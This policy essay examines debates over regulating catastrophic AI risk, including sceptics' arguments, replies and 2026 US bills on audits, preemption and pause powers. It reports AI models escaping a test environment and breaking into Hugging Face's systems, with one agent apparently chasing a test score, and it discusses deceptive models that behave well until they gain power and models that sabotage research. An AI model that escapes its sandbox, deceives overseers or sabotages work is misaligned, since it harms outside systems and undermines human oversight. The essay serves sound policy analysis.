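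Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because further observation is unlikely to show that the risk was zero all along.

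Their main reason for doubt is that organisations give a system power gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive model might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI helps them detect deception.

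They also reject calculations like the one above. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can responsibly fill in the "share of risk" column, and an estimate of 45% dependence is no better founded than one of 25%.

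They propose building resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. They would stop phishing with email filters and safer browsers, since a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They would also give defenders access to powerful models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

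Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with "nonproliferation", which they say includes licensing. They think nonproliferation would leave a few companies in control of models that everyone else depended on. A flaw in one of those models could then affect thousands of products at once, and a single theft could defeat the whole policy. Some restrictions would therefore have negative values of e in the formula. In the version of the example with more misuse, dependence would fall from 25% to about 11% if the catastrophe-specific measures made misuse and theft 5% worse instead of 5% better.

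In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argued that restrictions can keep a dangerous ability out of public hands for a few months at most, because openly available models follow closely behind the best private ones. To delay access longer, they argued, a government would need steadily harsher controls. They called an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government through emergency powers. In their view, the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

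These tests count against licensing more clearly than against some of the other measures. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a terrorist misuses its model, but it is directly responsible when the model breaks out of the company's own test environment. Restricting a company to prevent such a breakout is much closer to ordinary safety regulation. Similarly, a public model that copies a private one's abilities defeats a rule meant to keep those abilities scarce, but it doesn't weaken a requirement that companies monitor their own agents.

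Narayanan and Kapoor connect their doubts to politics because they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars and advocates of progress who opposed California's SB 1047 did so because its justification was unconvincing to anyone who didn't share its assumptions. Their account deserves some weight because they knew those opponents. But nearly all the bill's registered opponents were business associations, and the costs they faced would explain their opposition whatever they thought of the evidence.

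Weak support is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Voters ignored flood defences, for example, even though they were effective. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that governments have neglected resilience, which they consider well justified, and they blame a political system in which too many people can block action. They also noted that Congress had taken no concrete action on transparency and auditing, although both sides of the debate wanted it. If broadly accepted measures stall too, the failure of the five measures is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

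### The replies

The most detailed reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the expected pace of adoption, noting that doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. It argues that the least cautious users set the pace and that the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories therefore offers little protection from a feedback loop inside an AI laboratory.

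It also criticizes the idea of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a different kind of danger, but forecasters disagree widely about its probability too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to worry about the erosion of social trust, for which no precise model exists either.

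This part of the reply succeeds, because deep uncertainty about a probability is a reason to distrust any particular figure but not a reason to use zero. But it leaves open which figure a government should use, and the AI Futures Project admits that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war.

The reply then draws a comparison with the start of the Covid pandemic in March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in cases, while "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. The growthers were right, and waiting for proof did harm. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other alarms proved false, such as the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. One well-chosen success can't show that extrapolation usually works, but it does show that a government can make a serious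 mistake by treating a lack of proof as evidence of safety.

The deepest disagreement is about defence. Hardening computer systems works against ordinary criminals, but the AI Futures Project compares a superintelligent opponent to a hostile intelligence service. An agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that its staff include spies. If the AI systems guarding a network are misaligned, giving defenders more AI doesn't help. Resilience would therefore have a high e for misuse and a low one for loss of control, much as in the invented example.

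Others accept part of each case. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong, but argues that the policy conclusions drawn from that view may be correct, because it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. So a person can expect AI to be extremely dangerous and still oppose several of the five measures.

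### How the break-in at Hugging Face bears on the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and less when companies develop it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with consequential work. This is direct evidence against relying on systems having to earn trust gradually before they can do harm. It suggests that loss of control inside AI companies should be given a larger share of the risk than a sceptic would have assigned it in 2025.

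How much larger is less clear. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security start-up and used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", but that models had since become powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems. He expected people to see the incident later as an inflection point. But the damage the companies disclosed was limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that one of the agents wrote "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" before it escaped, which fits a model trying to get a good test score. The break-in shows that the internal pathway exists, but not that it leads all the way to catastrophe.

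Narayanan and Kapoor have said that they would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, although they expect a shortage of real-world data and experience to limit it. The roughly doubled pace of progress in METR's study of Anthropic is a partial step toward recursive self-improvement, but it is also compatible with their view if the acceleration soon reaches those limits.

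### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that current methods hadn't solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both sides wanted independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems during training as well as at the end. They also thought that very rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their framework would have failed if, within a decade, companies built and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people can.

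The leading sceptics therefore support much of the five measures, including audits before release and information about automated research. They object mainly to licences and other restrictions on who may build or publish a model. In the original example, suppose the parts both camps accept provide half of the catastrophe-specific effect on each pathway. Losing only the disputed parts would then remove about 23% of the total risk reduction instead of 45%. This assumes that an audit still reduces risk when nobody has the power to stop the work it examines. If it doesn't, the disputed parts provide considerably more than half of the catastrophe-specific effect.

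## Strategies for winning support

Sceptics who accept audits and monitoring rarely lobby for them, so their agreement doesn't give the five measures active supporters. Campaigners can look for people who want the same rule for a different reason, make a rule easier for companies to accept, or wait for an event that weakens the opposition. They tried some version of all three in 2026.

### A second reason that is true

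Advocates of a safety rule can win over people who don't fear catastrophe by showing that the rule would also solve another problem they have. For example, advocates can argue that tests for scheming also help address insider threats.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has made a case for testing before release that people who think AI takeover is a fantasy can easily accept. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* proposes mandatory tests of frontier models, led by the National Security Agency, on the grounds that some models can find and exploit serious software flaws faster than people can. But this argument also shaped the bill. Criminals can't use a model until it is public, so Warner would test models before their public release, which could leave months of internal use uncovered. His summary of the bill doesn't mention deception or loss of control.

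Child safety has more support among voters than cybersecurity, but a Utah bill that included it still failed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wanted frontier developers to publish plans for child protection as well as catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator, so the fight evidently didn't ruin his standing with voters, though one local race is not enough evidence that the bill helped him.

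A second reason can also win support for a different rule from the one campaigners most want. In March 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill that would require AI companies to disclose how they train and test their largest models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that the entertainment union SAG-AFTRA, the nonprofit Mental Health America and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it. Actors have an obvious interest in knowing whose work a company trained on, but that gives them little reason to campaign for tests of whether a model sabotages its successor.

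### A place in a larger bill

Legislators often pass an unpopular or obscure measure by attaching it to something their colleagues want. The Great American AI Act was an attempt to do this for frontier AI safety measures. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

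The first part of the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks that covered internal deployment, report serious incidents, and hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls these audits a dramatic expansion of the idea in Illinois's SB 315. The rest offered something to many other groups. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists scholarships, AI centres at up to eight community colleges, grants for people who maintain open-source software, and a study of liquid cooling.

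The bundle won over few of the groups it might have attracted. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). They objected that it blocked state laws and favoured the AI industry. The workforce provisions also offered workers little in return, since they were mostly surveys, forecasts and studies. One of the stronger provisions would have made employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, but it would not have protected any jobs. The industry group NetChoice attacked the audits.

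In July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Bundling them earlier may not have been a mistake, because the package had drawn attention to them and the sponsors could still attach them to another bill. The annual defence bill is an attractive option because Congress nearly always passes it, but opponents can use it too. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* describes a threat in 2025 to use the defence bill to limit states' power over AI.

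### Trading for preemption

The Great American AI Act also offered companies relief from state laws in exchange for federal duties. Such relief appeals to companies because they dislike following different rules in different states. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. He argued that courts would probably consider a state law's practical effects as well as its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court treated a California restriction on meat sales as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow the state to impose. By the same reasoning, a state rule about how chatbots treat children might be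 preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models.

Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and a three-year ban would stop them from responding to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He also thought the trade was politically foolish, because it threatened child-safety laws that had strong supporters and offered those supporters nothing in return. He proposed "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal rule would replace only state rules on the same subject, such as audits or reporting.

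The reaction supports his political point. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. According to Roll Call, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants federal audits, called preemption a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Trading preemption for frontier rules therefore turned some of the most committed supporters of those rules against the bill.

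Trahan and Obernolte then narrowed the clause, and Trahan later narrowed it again. The table draws on two documents from her office, a summary of the June draft and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), and on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Version | State laws that would give way |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Any law specifically targeting the development of AI models, for three years |
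| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Trahan's update, November | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

The Washington Examiner reported that even the June draft would not have affected Illinois's SB 315. Bullock's view that it would have is more convincing, because the draft defined development to include testing whether a model met safety thresholds. The July bill has a narrower clause, but its summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

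Each change made the bill easier for states and safety groups to accept, but reduced what companies would get in return. Under the November version, a developer could still face a stricter law in California. Trahan may need less support from the industry in a Democratic House, but she still needs the president's support. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so broader preemption could return in exchange for the president's signature.

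Companies may also be unable to get preemption without Congress. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can abolish state AI laws alone. If courts agree, Congress's offer of preemption becomes more valuable to companies.

A one-to-one trade works well for audits and incident reports, which some states already require. It works much less well for the more restrictive measures, such as a limit on the speed of AI research or a power to halt training, because no state has these to give up.

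### Costs that wait for a danger

A rule can also be written to cost companies very little unless a specified danger appears. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Loss of control is one of the causes it covers.

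A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Developers could demand a rapid hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored this form of pause capacity, although hardly anyone outside AI safety had campaigned for it.

A standby power to order a halt should bother a sceptic less than a permanent restriction, because the sceptic thinks it is unlikely to be used. Suppose a halt would cost a company $500 million. If the company thinks there is a 2% chance of a halt each year, the expected cost is $10 million a year. A company that considers the danger nearly imaginary might put the chance at 0.1%, for an expected cost of $500,000 a year.

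That calculation no longer holds if the company distrusts the government. Adding a 1% chance of a mistaken or politically motivated order would raise the sceptic's expected cost to $5.5 million. This worry is reasonable because a provisional order under the bill could stop a company's work for 45 days on a preliminary finding, whereas ARI's proposed order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. But the bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies some protection from improvised orders like the one against Anthropic in June, although an administration might still cite a different reason.

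A conditional rule can also become so undemanding that it hardly applies. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. The bill would cover fewer dangerous models as training became more efficient.

### Asteroids and failing banks

Governments have occasionally paid in advance for rare disasters, and two American programmes have lasted long enough to learn from.

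The search for dangerous asteroids began with a small group of astronomers and a few members of Congress, notably George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave scars the size of the Earth. The committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue large objects, and in 1998 the agency gave itself ten years to find 90% of those at least a kilometre across. It reached that target around 2010. In 2005 Congress added a much harder goal for 140-metre objects, in a section of a NASA authorisation bill that Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had promoted.

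The mandate lasted partly because few people had much reason to fight it. It also gave NASA a numerical target and a deadline, so anyone could see that the agency was behind. Funding came slowly, and NASA missed the 2020 deadline with fewer than half the objects found. Its search budget was only about $4 million in 2009 but had grown to $40 million by 2014, partly because the Obama administration planned to send astronauts to an asteroid, which gave the search a second use. The government later dropped the mission but kept searching. By then NASA had a planetary defence office, and scientists and contractors were working on a dedicated space telescope.

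Advocates of AI safety measures could copy the numerical target and the permanent office, but they can't easily avoid opposition, so bank regulation is a better comparison.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required large banks to write "living wills", which are plans for closing down without a public bailout. Supporters of the Act included the Obama administration, the bank regulator Sheila Bair, and a coalition of unions and consumer groups. Many of them cared more about other parts of the law, but voters were angry about bailouts and could understand plans meant to prevent them. G20 leaders had also called for such plans, so American banks could expect their foreign rivals to write them too.

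Banks spent staff time and legal fees on the plans in ordinary years, but regulators could impose serious penalties for a bad one. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found a plan not credible, they could limit the bank's growth or make it hold more capital, and eventually order it to sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. That December they rejected Wells Fargo's plan again and temporarily barred the bank from expanding in some areas. Regular deadlines and the threat of penalties kept banks and regulators working on the plans after public anger had faded.

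Congress still narrowed the requirement in 2018, raising the main threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $210 billion, collapsed five years later, and regulators had to improvise a guarantee for all its depositors. A better plan might not have stopped a run that took barely two days, but the case shows how an industry can get a precaution weakened once the last disaster seems distant.

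An AI law could require frontier developers to write a similar shutdown plan, explaining how they would halt training, disable internal agents and keep essential customers running. Officials could make each company rehearse its plan, and limit the size of its next training run if the rehearsal failed. Legislators would not have to judge how likely loss of control is to pass such a law. A company that already had something like OpenAI's Control Room could comply fairly cheaply.

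### Text ready for the next incident

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy to explain why prepared proposals matter. He described three streams that usually run separately: problems that get attention, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when an event or a change of government lets someone join them. It often closes within weeks or months, too soon to write a good law from scratch.

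The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June shows what can happen without a law prepared in advance. Bullock argues that the government was caught by surprise and improvised with powers designed for other purposes. He wants Congress to build expertise in a federal agency before a crisis, because officials can't learn to run a complicated regulatory system in a few days.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had the bill ready to introduce on July 23, the same week a model escaped from its developer's test environment. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Alarm rose again in September. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay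 a recess until members had passed safeguards. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that progress might be slow.

By the end of November Congress had still passed nothing. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognized problem and a proposal, but the politics were unfavorable because Republican leaders saw no urgency and the sponsors were relatively junior. The new Congress changes the politics, but it may take another incident to revive attention, and advocates can't control when one happens.

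Bills drafted before a crisis can pass with too little scrutiny. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the law included surveillance powers that officials had sought for years. That speed left members little time to ask which powers the attacks had made necessary. Drafters of AI rules could reduce this risk by publishing the text well before an incident and inviting criticism. They could also prepare separate bills for different events. The theft of a model would call for better security, while evidence of a model sabotaging research would justify stricter checks on internal use.

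### Equal rules for rivals

A company that would accept a precaution may still refuse to adopt it alone. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and was the largest producer, had opposed limits on these ozone-damaging chemicals. In 1986 it supported international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors, and it expected to sell substitutes. DuPont's change of position and the scientific evidence both contributed to the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed the next year.

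Anthropic's request for a legal waiting period follows similar logic. Other AI companies have mostly asked for milder uniform rules. The industry group TechNet supports federal transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government, but it opposed California's SB 53 unless the bill was amended. Companies are likely to support a uniform rule that requires roughly what they already do, but such a rule would not reduce much additional risk.

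Lawmakers also need to take care in defining which rivals a rule covers. The FRONTIER Act exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, which Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, presented as protection for start-ups. A company needs a framework or a compliance audit only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A competitor that spent $300 million a year would be exempt from both, even if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a leading company could fairly complain about that. Foreign developers who sell nothing in the United States would be even harder to reach.

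### Mass campaigns

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s shows how far a mass campaign about catastrophe can go. It made a simple demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but about three weeks later it voted to release money for the new MX missile.

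Historians still argue about whether the nuclear freeze movement pushed President Reagan towards arms control. It clearly made members of Congress want to be seen supporting a freeze, which was easier than giving up a weapons programme. An AI campaign could face the same problem if lawmakers endorsed human control in general and then voted against a power to stop a training run.

Broad campaigns have been more successful at blocking AI laws than at passing them. The Carnegie Endowment recorded that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to defeat an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI, after opposition from child-safety groups, state officials of both parties and many others. These groups could defend the states' right to write their own rules without agreeing on a federal one. To campaign for scheming tests, they would have to agree on something much more specific.

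### Stopping data centres

Among proposals to slow AI development, a moratorium on data centres has the most grassroots support. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national halt to new construction. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium that would last until Congress passed safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. People worried about catastrophe can support a moratorium because training AI depends on the computing power in data centres, while people who live nearby can support it because of concerns about electricity prices, water or land.

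Moratoriums on data centres would constrain AI, but they would not specifically target frontier developers. Goldman Sachs thought short-term bans could affect 45% of the planned expansion in American data centres. If moratoriums stopped that entire share, and computing capacity would otherwise have doubled in two years, total capacity would be about 22% lower than planned. Developers could protect their largest training runs by leaving less capacity for customers, or by building in another county or country. Hospitals would face the same shortage as frontier laboratories, and the moratoriums would not give inspectors the right to examine models.

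The coalition could also dissolve once neighbours got what they wanted. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise other customers' bills. Warner's framework would make data centres disclose their energy and water use, and would restrict a valuable tax break to buildings that meet high environmental standards. Either policy might satisfy a family worried about its electricity bill without slowing AI development.

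The two groups do share an interest, at least for now, in preventing the federal government from taking over AI regulation. The AI Now Institute asks opponents of data centres to defend local and state authority over AI in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, part of a website for those opponents. This is a more stable basis for cooperation than a moratorium, because it could succeed even if the neighbours stopped fighting once their bills fell.

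### Which strategy suits which measure

Oversight of internal use has the best justification besides preventing catastrophe, because it would also protect companies such as Hugging Face. It is already in the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use. Tests for scheming could begin in government purchasing, where an agency can demand evidence about a model without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry.

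Limits on automated research have no visible victim to rally support, so they have to impose little burden until a danger appears and apply equally to competitors. The security argument for licensing is strong, but companies will fight the delay it causes, so its supporters probably need an incident and a text prepared in advance. The capacity to pause closely resembles a bank's wind-down plan.

| Measure | Most suitable strategies | Likeliest failure |
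|---|---|---|
| Oversight of internal use | Second justification; larger bill; one-to-one preemption | The law covers attacks on outsiders but not sabotage inside the company |
| Tests for scheming | Second justification through government purchasing | Agencies test the products they buy and miss unreleased models |
| Limits on automated research | Conditional costs; equal rules | Companies dispute the trigger, or foreign rivals keep going |
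| Licensing | Second justification; text ready for an incident | Officials test only for hacking |
| Pause capacity | Conditional costs, with shutdown plans and rehearsals | Congress raises the threshold once the alarm fades |

These matches are judgements based on a handful of cases, most of them unfinished. The table omits mass campaigning, which suits simple demands, because only pause capacity is simple enough to explain in a slogan. Even a campaign on that issue could frighten off politicians if it called for an actual pause, when they would have accepted a power to pause held in reserve.

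### The honesty objection

Campaigners who fear losing control of AI but talk only about electricity bills or hackers may be misleading the people they recruit. Immanuel Kant offered a useful standard in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while its purpose stays secret. A security official who learned that the researchers who wrote a test for AI scheming also feared AI takeover would probably still want the test. But a resident who joined a campaign for lower bills might feel used if its organisers rejected a deal that lowered bills because their real aim was to stop AI.

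People in a coalition don't owe each other a full list of their motives. Unions and environmentalists often support the same bill for different reasons, and everyone involved knows it. Campaigners are being deceptive when they hide a reason that would change their allies' minds, or offer one they don't believe. Deception is also risky, because AI safety groups ask the public to trust their warnings about dangers it can't see, and they could lose that trust if a strategy memo leaked.

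A law promoted for purposes other than preventing catastrophe may end up serving only those purposes. Officials will spend their budget on the stated purpose, and courts may use it to interpret unclear clauses. Drafters can guard against this by writing the less popular purpose into the text, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do by naming loss of control. This may drive away some allies, but it gives officials clear authority to look for the danger.

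If a reason other than preventing catastrophe justifies the whole burden of a rule, campaigners have little to hide. More often, that reason justifies only part of the burden. For example, protecting Hugging Face is a poor reason to check whether a model has tampered with its successor's training. Campaigners who want that check have to argue that loss of control is a serious risk.
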